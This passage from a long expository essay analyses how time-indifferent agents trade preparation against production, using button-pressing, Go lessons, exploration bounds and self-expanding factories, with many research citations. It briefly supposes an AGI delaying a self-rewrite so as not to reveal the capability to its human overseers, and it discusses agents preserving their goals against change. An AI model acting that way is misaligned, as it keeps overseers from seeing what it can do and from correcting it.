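Researchers have also looked for an endless series of proof systems in which each proves that everything the next one proves is true. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, a note from a December 2013 MIRI workshop, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that the systems in such a series have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains the ordinary numbers and also extra "numbers" larger than all of them. In such a model, the statement "the agent presses on day *n*" can be true for an *n* that comes after every ordinary day. The systems can therefore be consistent and still prove that the agent will press the button, even if it never does.

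Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* avoids this by having each system prove only that the next is consistent. This is enough for goals such as "do not destroy the world", provided that a computer could in principle check whether the world has survived up to any given day. If the claim that the agent will never destroy the world is false, the world is destroyed on some particular day and a calculation can confirm it, so a consistent system cannot prove the claim. This argument does not apply to "the agent will press the button eventually", because even if that claim is false, no day's events can refute it when another day always follows.

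Discounting can put a goal into the form that Fallenstein's systems handle, because it limits how much the remaining future can matter. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, everything after day 100 carries less than 0.003% of the total weight. Fallenstein and Soares use this property to let an agent justify an unlimited series of rewrites. A time-indifferent agent with an endless future has no such limit, and Fallenstein and Soares leave a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

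### A later self with a different goal

The agent in the button problem assumes that its later self will still want the button pressed. Omohundro expected advanced AI systems to preserve their utility functions, because a system whose utility function changed would usually do less to achieve its present goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its utility function.

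They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The case for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality. Suppose that on Monday an agent wants the button pressed, but it drops the goal that night and does not press the button on Tuesday. By then it no longer has the goal, so it is not neglecting the means to anything it wants. *Wide-scope* accounts of rationality, such as the one in *Defending the wide-scope approach to instrumental reason*, contain a similar idea. On these accounts, rationality requires an agent either to intend the necessary means to its end or not to intend the end, so an agent can comply by giving up the end.

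Critics replied that the agent acts irrationally on Monday, because it still has the goal when it decides to drop it and can see that dropping it will leave the button unpressed. Southan and his co-authors had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive oneself of a means one will need, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time the failure occurs. One critic answered that neglecting a necessary means is irrational whether or not the agent later fails at something it still wants. On this view, the agent is already irrational on Monday, when it neglects the necessary means of keeping its goal.

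For the agents considered here, the critics have the stronger case. A time-indifferent gold maximiser assigns utility to whole histories, and on Monday it compares them using Monday's utility function. Histories in which it stops wanting gold usually contain less gold, so it avoids them. An agent that scored each day by the utility function it had that day would be indifferent to losing its goal, but it would also have a reason to give itself a very easy goal. Southan has replied that keeping a goal usually does help to achieve it, and that the paper does not predict that AI systems will change their goals. It claims only that means-rationality does not forbid the change.

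The dispute assumes that an irrational agent must be irrational at some moment. Andreou (2023) discusses a proposal by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. This fits the button problem well, because waiting on any single day is harmless if the agent presses later, but an agent that waits every day never presses the button. If Tenenbaum is right, an agent that abandons its goal might also be irrational over the whole period, even if Southan and his co-authors are right about each moment.

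### A later self with a different schedule

A later self can also have the same goal but disagree about timing. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that discounts hyperbolically. In their example, an agent multiplies a reward $t$ days away by $1/(1+t)$. On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 units that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the options are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, so it wants its later self to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

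An agent that foresees this cannot rely on its later self to do a task. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to a person who wants to clean a room tomorrow but knows they will be just as reluctant then. The person might clean half the room today, or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is not clean by the next day.

An AGI might instead be able to rewrite its utility function to get what it already wants. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing $1/(1+t)$ with $1/(1+t+m)$, where $m$ is the time since the rewrite. If the agent makes this change on Monday, $m$ is 1 on Tuesday. The options are again worth 8 and 10, so the agent waits for the 30.

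The agent might still put off the change, because rewriting itself could reveal to its human overseers that it is able to. Spending even a few nanoseconds on the change could also delay the agent's expansion, putting some resources out of reach as the universe expands. Because of relativity, a rule based on elapsed time also gives different results for an agent that has travelled near the speed of light.

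The agent could also bind its later self by reducing that self's intelligence, resources or information. Each of these would reduce later production, so distrust of a later self can be a reason to invest less. A time-indifferent agent avoids this conflict because it always gives every date the same weight. But without a disagreement about timing, it also lacks one reason not to leave the button to its later self.

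*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that an AGI able to rewrite its utility function could make a promise credible by giving itself a reason to keep it. But after breaking a promise, it could use the same ability to win back trust. It would then have less to lose by breaking its word, so others would have less reason to rely on its reputation.

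### From the button to gold

The agent in the button problem waits only because pressing now and pressing later are exactly equal in value. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that its later self fails to press, perhaps because the button breaks or the agent's goal changes. Waiting is then worth at most 0.999999, while pressing now is still worth 1, so the agent presses now. But the agent must recognise the risk, and one that believes it has proved that its later self will press treats the chance of failure as zero.

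The same reasoning applies to a gold maximiser that has nothing left to gain by investing. If something might destroy its ore, its furnace or the agent itself, it should cast the gold now. But a button press is permanent, whereas a finished bar can be stolen. If the agent wants the largest stock at a final date, and the only danger is a thief who would take ore and bars alike, casting early does not help. If it counts all the bars it has ever made, stolen bars still count, so it casts at once. An agent that counts bar-years has a reason to cast at once even without any risk, because delay reduces its total.

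The agent keeps investing despite a slight risk of loss, as long as investing raises its expected output. Suppose it can cast 100 bars today or 105 next year, with a 1% chance of losing everything in between. Waiting has an expected yield of 103.95 bars, so the agent waits. If the chance of loss is 5%, the expected yield falls to 99.75 bars and the agent casts today.

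## A Go player who can keep taking lessons

An agent may also put off production to learn. In a LessWrong discussion of discounting, one commenter imagined an agent that plans to play Go in a coffee shop forever. It gains one unit of utility for each win and loses one for each defeat. When it plays slowly, each game takes an hour and it wins 70% of them. When it plays quickly, each game takes 20 minutes and it wins 60%. Both plans have an infinite expected total, but their average rewards differ. Slow play earns 0.4 units an hour, while quick play earns 0.6 because the agent fits in three games.

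The commenter then adds a local professional who gives lessons. Each lesson takes a week away from the coffee shop, costs 50 units and turns 1% of the player's losses into wins. The cost is finite and the extra wins never end, so a player who does not discount should keep taking lessons forever. The commenter considers discounting the standard solution, and notes that a yearly chance of death would have the same effect.

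A lesson is an investment in the player's world model, since a stronger player is better at predicting where a move will lead. Unlike the goldsmith, who has one lump of ore to cast, the player can produce a little of its goal in any week, and this difference matters a great deal.

### How much study a finite life repays

Suppose the player plays only hour-long games, 40 a week. Without lessons it earns 16 units a week. After $n$ lessons it loses a fraction $0.3 \times 0.99^n$ of its games and earns $40 - 24 \times 0.99^n$ units a week. If it knows that it will live for $T$ weeks, it should take all its lessons at the start, so that each one improves as many games as possible. Its lifetime total is then

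$$V(n) = (T-n)\,(40 - 24 \times 0.99^n) - 50n$$

Subtracting $V(n)$ from $V(n+1)$ shows that one more lesson pays while

$$0.99^n\,\bigl(0.01(T-n) + 0.99\bigr) \ge 3.75$$

The first lesson costs 50 units plus a week's income of 16, and it raises weekly income by 0.24. The player needs 275 weeks of play to earn that back, so a player with less than about five years to live should take no lessons at all. Longer lives justify more of them:

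| Length of life | Best number of lessons | Share of life | Games lost afterwards | Total with lessons | Total without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,600 weeks (50 years) | 190 | 7.3% | 4.4% | 78,300 | 41,600 |
| 26,000 weeks (500 years) | 421 | 1.6% | 0.44% | 993,200 | 416,000 |
| 260,000 weeks (5,000 years) | 651 | 0.25% | 0.04% | 10,332,400 | 4,160,000 |

Each time the player's lifespan becomes ten times longer, the best number of lessons rises by about 230, which is how many it takes to cut the remaining losses to a tenth. The number of lessons therefore grows with the logarithm of the player's lifespan, and the share of its life spent on them shrinks towards zero. A player with 5,000 years ahead of it studies for twelve and a half years and then plays for the rest of its life.

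So a time-indifferent player with a very long life studies for longer than a short-lived player would, but still spends most of its life playing. Another lesson stops being worth a week of play while nearly all its life is still to come.

### Learning forever and playing almost all the time

If the player's life has no end, this calculation no longer gives a stopping point, because any plan with a finite number of lessons eventually falls behind a plan with one more. The player recovers the loss from the first lesson by week 276. Recovering the loss from the 1,001st takes about 8.7 million weeks, or 167,000 years, because by then the player loses only about one game in 77,000. A player that compares "play forever from now on" with "take one more lesson and then play forever" each week will always choose the lesson, so it never plays, and it loses 50 units a week.

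The comparison leaves out plans that mix lessons with play. Suppose the player takes lessons only in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the square numbers. By week 10,000 it has taken 100 lessons, which fill 1% of its time. By week 1,000,000 it has taken 1,000, which fill 0.1%. The share of its time spent on lessons falls towards zero, but it never stops learning, so the share of games it loses also falls towards zero. Its average reward is about 26.5 units a week over the first 10,000 weeks and 39.4 over the first million, and it approaches 40. No plan can have a higher long-run average, since a player that wins every game earns 40 units a week.

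The commenter is therefore right that the player should never stop taking lessons, but the player can keep taking them forever and still spend almost all its time playing.

Many other schedules also reach an average of 40, and those that start play early do not score higher by this measure. The overtaking criterion is more demanding, but no plan is best under it. If a plan contains finitely many lessons, adding one overtakes it. If it contains infinitely many and the player ever plays in the week before a lesson, swapping those two weeks gives a permanent lead, because the player then plays with more skill. The only plan left is to take a lesson every week, which is the worst plan.

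The player faces the same difficulty as the goldsmith, but it loses very little by settling for a good schedule. In the schedule of squares, taking the 100th lesson a week earlier would bring a one-time gain of about 0.09 units.

We can still compare schedules that all average 40 by how far they fall behind a perfect player that wins all its games from the first week. After a million weeks, the player using the squares is about 565,000 units behind, mostly because it learned slowly at first. Suppose another player takes a lesson whenever its age has grown by 1% since the last one. It studies almost continuously for its first two years and then less and less often. It also takes about 1,000 lessons in a million weeks, but it ends only about 100,000 units behind. A player that knew it would live exactly a million weeks could do little better, finishing about 80,000 units behind with its best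 plan.

### What information is worth when it is free

The player stops studying, or slows down, only because lessons cost something. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which rests on a simple inequality:

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

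The term $f(j,k)$ is what act $j$ contributes to expected utility when the observation has result $k$. On the left the agent chooses the best act for each result separately, while on the right it has to choose one act for all results.

When the ore lies in one of two valleys, the left side is 100 bars and the right side is 50, so the survey is worth 50 bars.

The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published related arguments before Good, in 1931. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, had already proved a similar result in a note that appeared much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). The note's editorial preamble presents the theorem as an explanation of why people should keep making new observations.

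The theorem alone gives an agent no reason to stop gathering information. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) argues that buyers who may inspect information before paying for it will want to inspect more and more at each step if inspection costs nothing. Good's conclusion applied only where the cost of an observation is negligible, and Wheeler reports that apparent exceptions are usually thought to hide some cost of learning. Once that cost is counted, the agent has to weigh it against the benefit of learning more.

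An endless future removes the trade-off for a time-indifferent agent. Each lesson takes a finite amount, such as 50 units and a week of play, while the earnings from a permanent improvement in skill grow without limit. Every lesson then counts as nearly free, whatever its price, and the commenter's argument follows. The schedule of squares avoids this outcome by limiting how often the player takes lessons, so that what it gives up for them shrinks to nothing as a share of its income.

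The theorem also has conditions apart from cost. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list them and cite the work showing what happens without each one. The agent must not expect its choice of act to change the probabilities of the states that matter. It must be dynamically consistent, which rules out the agents in earlier examples that make a plan and then abandon it. Its prior probabilities must also be well behaved in a technical sense. Other people's reactions to the lessons can also leave the player worse off, for example if the regulars in the coffee shop refuse to play anyone who has taken them. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false. These exceptions matter most when other agents are watching, and much less for a lone gold maximiser surveying an asteroid.

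London and Mohseni extend the idea from facts to values. An agent may not know what it wants in enough detail to choose well. A gold maximiser, for example, may never have considered whether alloys count. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility, and they recommend that an agent "refine, then maximize". But they calculate the gain as the expected value of the best option after refinement minus that of the best option before it, and deduct nothing for the time spent. An agent that could always draw a finer distinction would therefore need some other reason to stop refining and start maximising.

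### Learning by playing

The player has to stop playing to take lessons from the professional, but most agents can also learn while they produce. They do this by sometimes choosing an action that looks worse to find out whether it is. Researchers call this exploration, while exploitation means choosing the action that looks best. The simplest case is the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which slot machine to play.

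One approach, explore-then-commit, is to try every machine a fixed number of times and then play the most successful one forever. Suppose one machine pays a unit 60% of the time and another 50%. After 100 tries of each, the worse machine has about an 8% chance of looking better. After 400 tries of each, the chance is about 0.2%. The chance is never zero after any fixed number of tries, and an agent that commits to the wrong machine uses it forever, so its expected loss grows in proportion to time.

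To prevent this, the agent has to keep exploring, but not often. Each further batch of tries cuts the chance of error by a roughly constant factor. To make that chance inversely proportional to the time over which a mistake would lower its performance, the agent needs a number of tries that grows only with the logarithm of that time. The Go player's lessons follow the same pattern because each one removes a constant fraction of the remaining losses.

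Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no reliable learner can do better than this in a bandit problem. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, state the result in terms of regret, which is the reward that an agent with full knowledge could expect over $T$ steps minus what the learner actually gets. For any learner whose regret grows slowly in every environment of the relevant kind,

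$$\text{regret after } T \text{ steps} \;\ge\; K \log T$$

up to terms that grow more slowly than the logarithm. The constant $K$ depends on how hard the environment is to learn. The restriction to reliable learners is necessary because an agent that simply always played the left-hand machine would have no regret wherever that machine happened to be the best.

Boone and Maillard extend the bound from slot machines to environments in which actions change the agent's situation. They assume that there are finitely many states, that each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each state, and that the agent can get from any state to any other in finite time. The number of visits the agent must make to inferior regions then grows roughly as the logarithm of the time it has been running. It must also visit *all* the best regions more often than that, even where one would be enough to earn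 the highest average reward. They call this second requirement co-exploration. They also prove that computing the exact bound is extremely hard in general.

*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) presents an algorithm that achieves the bound. Like the endless Go player, the algorithm learns forever, never gets a fresh start and does not discount rewards. It estimates how much evidence it still needs to reject every model under which a different policy would be best. It explores when it has too little evidence and otherwise exploits what it knows. The loss from exploring grows only with $\log T$, so the average loss per step approaches zero.

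This is good evidence that an undiscounted, immortal learner need not get stuck in preparation. But the theorem is about the long run, and a good long-run average can hide a poor start. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, study this weakness in agents that know only a set of possible environments and judge a policy by its average reward in the worst of them. Any learner whose regret grows slowly in every environment in the set is optimal by that standard. But because it never stops exploring, its total reward can fall increasingly far behind the total implied by the worst-case average. If regret grows with $\sqrt{T}$, this deficit may too. The Go player using the squares has a similar problem, since by week $T$ its lessons alone have put it about $90\sqrt{T}$ units behind a perfect player.

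Wang and Si find a policy whose deficit stays within a fixed limit. The agent starts by acting as if it were in the worst environment, where it knows what to do, and keeps testing whether its observations fit. If they don't, it switches to learning for the rest of the current stage. Over time, the stages get longer and the test gives fewer false alarms. The agent loses a lot of reward to exploration only when it has evidence that its model is wrong. This does not improve on the logarithmic bound, because Wang and Si measure the deficit against what the agent could earn in the worst environment, while regret is measured against the best possible play in the actual one.

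### Agents that stop learning too soon

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) has an example that makes it easier to follow Hutter's claim that a discounting agent can settle on an inferior slot machine forever. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and 1/4 to it giving a reward from the beginning.

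With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the first step is worthwhile. On a scale where a steady reward of 1 has a value of 1, the try raises the agent's prospects from 0.5 to 0.5875. Now suppose the agent tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that the action will ever pay has fallen to 1/103. Another try is worth at most

$$\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103} \approx 0.455$$

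which is less than the 0.5 that the agent gets by leaving the action alone. It never tries again, and it never finds out if the action starts paying at step 150.

A time-indifferent agent with an endless life would keep checking. It could try the second action at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on without lowering its long-run average reward, and it would eventually discover the better reward if there were one. But it would gain little by checking forever. Before the first step, it would expect a long-run average of 0.75 units a step, compared with about 0.7475 for an agent that plans to stop checking after step 100.

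An agent that does not discount the future may still fail to explore if its initial beliefs discourage it. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable environment and weights each by a prior probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an example by Leike and Hutter in which AIXI has a "dogmatic" prior. The agent is almost certain that if it ever departs from a particular policy, it will receive zero reward forever. As long as that policy earns a tolerable reward, the agent follows it and never learns that the belief is false. Removing the discount factor would not help, because the agent expects the zero reward to last as long as any benefit from exploring could.

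### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter are more worried about agents that explore too much. They consider asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward in any computable environment eventually approaches the best they could get from their present position. The agents may discount in any way that gives all future rewards a finite total weight, so the danger is not limited to agents that don't discount the future.

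Such an agent must try everything. Suppose there is something that it has done only five times and will never do again, even though the opportunity keeps recurring. Everything it has seen is also consistent with an environment in which the sixth attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. In that environment the agent would forever fall short, which contradicts the guarantee. It therefore has to make the sixth attempt, and for the same reason the seventh and every one after that. (The argument assumes that the agent is not already heading for near-maximal rewards forever.)

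An agent that keeps trying something with some minimum chance of destroying it will eventually be destroyed. If the risk is one in a thousand each time, it has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a less than 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, where incapacitated means that it no longer has any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

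Exploring less and less often does not protect an agent. Two of the agents in their survey, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to gain enough information, much as an agent that valued knowledge for itself would. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so they explore more and more rarely. But they still try everything infinitely often, which is enough to destroy them. Boone's algorithm avoids this only because he assumes that the agent can always get back to any state. Hutter pointed out in 2006 that the real world is not like this, because someone who loses an arm can't get it back.

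*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces an agent with a similar guarantee. The agent learns the value of actions directly, without an explicit model of its environment, and the paper proves that it eventually comes within a small margin of optimal, provided that its initial assumptions do not rule out the truth. An agent can therefore learn to act well without refining a world model. But this agent still has to learn from experience, and the argument about trying everything would also apply to it if its guarantee covered the same environments and the imagined reward exceeded its prospects by more than the margin.

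An agent that maximises expected utility has no obligation to try everything. It can weigh the danger of the next experiment against what it expects to learn, and for the Go player this produces a surprisingly definite answer. Suppose that each lesson carries a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that ends the player's career. If it takes lessons forever, however rarely, it is certain to have the accident, and its long-run average is zero. If it takes $n$ lessons and then only plays, its expected long-run average is

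$$0.9999^n \times (40 - 24 \times 0.99^n)$$

This is highest at 409 lessons, at about 38 units a week. Another lesson would reduce losses by too little to justify its risk. Taking the lessons earlier is also better than taking them later, so even the overtaking criterion, applied to expected totals, now has a best plan, which is to take 409 lessons first and then play forever. The player has an optimal policy, even without discounting or a fixed end to its life, because learning can do permanent damage. Cohen and colleagues reach a similar view of AIXI, which may stop exploring when it judges that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and they call this behaviour reasonable.

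They propose their own agent, Mentee, which never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor for short periods, is more likely to do so when it expects to learn a lot, and does so less and less as it learns. In a simple test environment, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. But it is only guaranteed to perform at least as well as the mentor in the long run, not to do better. It is also only as safe as the mentor, and a gold maximiser that already knows as much as anyone might not be able to find a mentor.

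### Knowledge that goes out of date

The Go player can study less and less often because each lesson stays useful forever. The LessWrong commenter also described a player who has a small stroke every six months that turns 5% of its wins into losses, and an insight every year that turns 10% of its losses into wins, but did not work out the long-run result. If the insight comes just after every second stroke, the player's share of wins settles between about 48% and 53%, whatever it was at the start. A stroke removes more wins when the player wins often, and an insight adds more when it loses often, so the two effects eventually balance.

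The same thing happens to a healthy player whose opponents change. Suppose that each year new styles of play turn 1% of the player's wins into losses. If it stops taking lessons, or takes them ever more rarely, it ends up losing almost every game. The best plan with a fixed number of lessons per year is to take six as soon as the year's changes arrive. The player then wins about 86% of its games and spends nearly 12% of its time on lessons forever. Its average never comes close to 40 units a week, but it still plays in most weeks.

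Changes that the agent can rarely observe are harder to deal with. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores at random with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. If some feature of its environment can be observed only at intervals that double each time, the agent may never explore at the right moment. If it explored more often, the same problem would arise with rarer events.

### Lessons that never lose their effect

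The first lesson raises the player's income by 0.24 units a week, the hundredth by about 0.09 and the thousandth by about 0.00001. If every lesson instead added the full 0.24, the stakes would have to rise with the player's skill, because no player can win more than all its games. The best number of lessons in a life of $T$ weeks would then be about $T/2 - 137$. A player with 50 years to live would study for 45% of that time, and one with 5,000 years would study for 49.9%.

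The player no longer spends a smaller share of a longer life on lessons, and if it lives forever, its average reward no longer has a maximum. A player that studies only in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has an average income that grows without limit, but it falls further and further behind a player that studies every second week. Over any long period, even the second player earns only about half of what it could have earned if it had known when the period would end, studied for the first half and played for the rest.

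## A factory that can build more factories

A Go lesson improves the player but does not produce more lessons. If a factory's machines can make more machines, however, each new machine speeds up later growth. This gives an agent a strong reason to acquire resources before it makes any gold.

Suppose that a factory of size $K$ can make $K$ bars of gold a year, or it can use the same capacity to make machines and grow at a rate $g$ a year. The agent has $T$ years left, knows this, and wants to make as many bars as possible. If it starts at size $K_0$, invests for $s$ years and then only produces, its total is

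$$K_0\,e^{gs}\,(T-s)$$

Investing for longer gives the agent a larger factory but leaves less time to use it. Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $g(T-s)=1$, so the best time to switch is

$$s = T-\frac{1}{g}$$

With growth of 5% a year and 1,000 years to go, the agent invests for 980 years and produces for 20. It switches with 20 years left because capacity that could have made one bar today adds 0.05 bars a year to later output if invested, and so takes 20 years to recover the bar. An agent with less than 20 years left should therefore never invest, and one with a million years left should still produce for only the last 20. The agent thus spends a larger share of a longer life on investment, unlike the Go player with ordinary lessons, who spends a smaller share on preparation.

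The agent can miss the best date by a few years without losing much. Starting production ten years early yields 91% of the maximum, and starting ten years late yields 82%. If it starts 100 years before the end, it gets only 9%.

### Why the agent switches all at once

The formula compares only plans with a single switch, so it leaves open whether a plan that makes some gold along the way could do better. Calogero (2020), in *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, proves that no such plan does better when $g = 1$, in which case the switch comes one unit of time before the end.

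The proof uses a shadow price, which is the amount of gold that one more unit of capacity would add by the end. In the last 20 years of the example, a unit of capacity makes one bar a year, so its price in bars equals the number of years left. Before that, the agent can reinvest what the unit produces, and the price is about 5% higher for each additional year left. With 100 years left, it is about 1,090 bars. The capacity used to make one bar could instead add 0.05 units of capacity, worth about 55 bars, so the agent invests. The same comparison applies to every unit of output that year, so if investing one unit is worthwhile, investing all of them is too.

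Biologists use the same model for annual plants, with leaves and stems as the capital and seeds as the gold. *Is timing of reproduction according to temperature sums an optimal strategy?* (Johansson and Bolmgren, 2019) covers the case where the growth rate varies over the season. The best time to start flowering is when the growth rates for the remaining days add up to 1. A plant that grows at a steady 2% a day should therefore flower for the last 50 days of the season, and one that grows at 1% a day should flower for the last 100.

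Real plants cannot sense how warm the rest of the season will be. Many seem to flower after a certain amount of accumulated warmth, which gives the best date only if the season's total warmth is the same every year. In an unusually long season, they flower too early. The gold maximiser's rule also depends on how much time is left, so an agent with only a record of past growth cannot apply it.

Johansson and Bolmgren also find that the best date stays the same if the plant loses leaves and seeds at equal rates. Likewise, if thieves take 1% of the machines and 1% of the gold each year, the date stays the same for an agent that wants the largest final stock of gold. If machines wear out at 1% a year but gold lasts forever, the agent starts making gold a little earlier, about 22 years before the end.

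Wenk and Falster (2015), in *Quantifying and understanding reproductive allocation schedules in plants*, reviewed 34 studies and found that most perennial plants shift their resources to reproduction gradually, though some species shift them all abruptly. They attribute the difference to unpredictable environments and to returns that are not proportional to the resources used. In one cactus, for example, insects destroy a larger share of the flowers when the plant devotes more energy to reproduction, so it does better to start earlier and reproduce more slowly. A gold maximiser whose furnaces wasted more ore at higher speeds would have a similar reason to spread out its casting.

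### Bars that keep counting, and machines made of gold

Suppose the agent counts bar-years instead of bars made. A factory of size $K$ that produces for the last $\tau$ years makes $K\tau$ bars, which last for $\tau/2$ years on average. The agent therefore maximises $K_0e^{gs}(T-s)^2/2$ and switches at $T - 2/g$. In the example, it starts making bars in year 960 instead of year 980.

Calogero gets the same result from an economy with two sectors. One sector makes machines, and each new machine goes either to that sector or to a second one that makes consumer goods. The planner wants to maximize total consumption over a fixed period. A machine in the second sector produces goods until the period ends, just as a bar keeps yielding bar-years, so the mathematics is the same.

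The capital might also be the raw material. If the machines are made of gold and the agent wants as many bars as possible at the final date, every year of waiting gives it 5% more gold to melt. It should therefore wait until there is just enough time left to melt everything. If it counts bar-years instead, melting everything at $s$ gives $K_0e^{gs}(T-s)$. This is the first formula again, so the agent melts the machines in year 980.

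### Endless growth without a final year

If time and growth are both endless, the agent has no best date to switch, because each later date eventually overtakes the one before.

The Go player with ordinary lessons could escape a similar problem by studying less and less often. A factory owner could try investing a fixed share of the factory's output and making gold with the rest. If the owner invests 99%, the factory makes gold from the first day and its output grows by 4.95% a year. But after 1,000 years the owner has only 1.7% as much gold as a plan designed for that date would have made, and after 10,000 years less than 0.02%. Investing 99.9% eventually produces more gold than investing 99%, but investing everything produces none.

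No other plan can keep its total gold above even a fixed fraction of the maximum. Whenever the agent makes gold, its factory shrinks relative to one that has invested everything from the start. The maximum total of gold grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 20 years, so gold made long ago soon becomes a negligible share of it. To keep up, the agent would have to make more gold again and again, and each time its factory would fall behind by a similar share of the other factory's size, until nothing was left. The Go player can get close to its maximum skill with a small amount of further study, but exponential growth has no maximum to approach.

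*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* describes an immortal agent that never taps a reservoir whose value doubles at every step while its upkeep stays fixed. If the reservoir starts at 10 units and upkeep takes 1 unit a step, tapping it after ten steps yields 10,240 units for 10 units of upkeep. Ordinary discounting does not get the agent to tap it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reservoir's present value still rises by 80% at each step, and waiting becomes unattractive only when the factor is below one half.

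The paper connects this to how reinforcement learning programs estimate value. These programs commonly define the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. If expected rewards grow faster than discounting shrinks them, this definition gives no finite value. An agent that never calculates such a value can still be vulnerable if it acts as if it did.

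A related game in the paper adds risk by letting the agent choose, at each turn, to leave with its winnings or flip a coin. Suppose heads triples the winnings. If the coin lands tails, the game ends and the agent loses all its winnings and receives a penalty that rises with the number of turns. Once the winnings are large enough, flipping again always has a higher expected payout than leaving, but an agent that keeps flipping is certain to get tails eventually.

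### Growth that slows down

Exponential growth requires every part of the factory to keep multiplying, which cannot last if the agent spreads through space at a limited speed. Suppose instead that its capital grows with the cube of time, like the volume it can reach, so that it is $cs^3$ after $s$ years of investment. Suppose also that the agent must stop expanding when it starts to make gold. Its total is then

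$$c\,s^3\,(T-s)$$

This is highest when $3(T-s)=s$, so the agent switches at three quarters of $T$. With 1,000 years, it expands for 750 and produces for 250. If capital grew in proportion to $s^n$, the best time to switch would be $nT/(n+1)$. For $n = 1$ this is half of $T$, which is close to the result for the Go player whose lessons never lose their effect.

With endless time, three quarters of $T$ is infinitely far away, so there is again no best date to switch to production. But mixing investment with production works much better here than under exponential growth. Suppose the agent always spends three quarters of its time investing and the rest producing, alternating in short shifts. By any late date, it has made about a quarter as much gold as the best plan for that date would have. Under exponential growth, this fraction falls towards zero for every plan.

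The result also assumes that the agent must stop expanding when it starts to produce, which is doubtful for expansion through space. Once the frontier is moving outwards at top speed, more machines in the interior cannot make it go faster. If a negligible share of the agent's resources can keep the frontier moving, the agent can use everything behind the frontier to make gold. Over $T$ years it makes $cT^4/4$ bars, about 2.4 times as many as under the three-quarters rule. This plan is ahead of every other from the start, so the agent has no reason to delay production and has a best plan even if time is endless.

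A limit on total capital has a similar effect, but the agent still invests at first. Suppose the factory grows by 5% a year until it is a million times its original size and then can't grow any more. It reaches this ceiling after about 276 years, and the agent should invest until then. If the agent paused for a year to make gold earlier, it would gain a year of output from a smaller factory but lose a year of output at the ceiling. An agent with an endless future also invests for 276 years and then makes gold forever.

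Real growth might slow gradually as it approaches a ceiling. If growth is logistic, so that the growth rate is proportional to the room left, an agent with 1,000 years switches at about year 345, when its factory has reached 97% of the ceiling. An agent with a million years switches at about year 493. An agent with endless time again has no best date to switch, but it loses very little by switching when its factory is almost at its maximum size, as with lessons of diminishing value.

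| Growth and goal | Switch in a 1,000-year life | Switch in a million-year life |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% a year, counting bars made | 980 | 999,980 |
| 5% a year, counting bar-years | 960 | 999,960 |
| 5% a year, melting the capital for bars at the end | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cube of time, expansion stops during production | 750 | 750,000 |
| 5% a year up to a ceiling of a million times | 276 | 276 |

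How long a long-lived agent prepares therefore depends more on how its capital grows than on which kind of gold it counts.

### Discounting and the size of the galaxy

The effect of discounting also depends heavily on the growth law. With endless growth of 5% a year, as with the improving furnace, an agent produces only if it discounts at more than 5%. With cubic growth and an expansion that has to stop, any discount rate $\rho$ above zero eventually makes an agent with an endless future produce. It switches to production after $3/\rho$ years, which is 60 years at 5%, 300 years at 1% and 3,000 years at 0.1%.

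Phil Goetz uses the same contrast in *Rationalists don't care about the future* to argue that agents who discount exponentially have almost no interest in the distant future. He imagines colonists spreading at the speed of light from the centre of the Milky Way, which he treats as a flat disc of 100 billion stars. After $t$ years they have reached about $120t^2$ stars, and utility in each year is proportional to that number. He bases his discount rate on investment returns, so a reward loses half its value for every ten years of delay.

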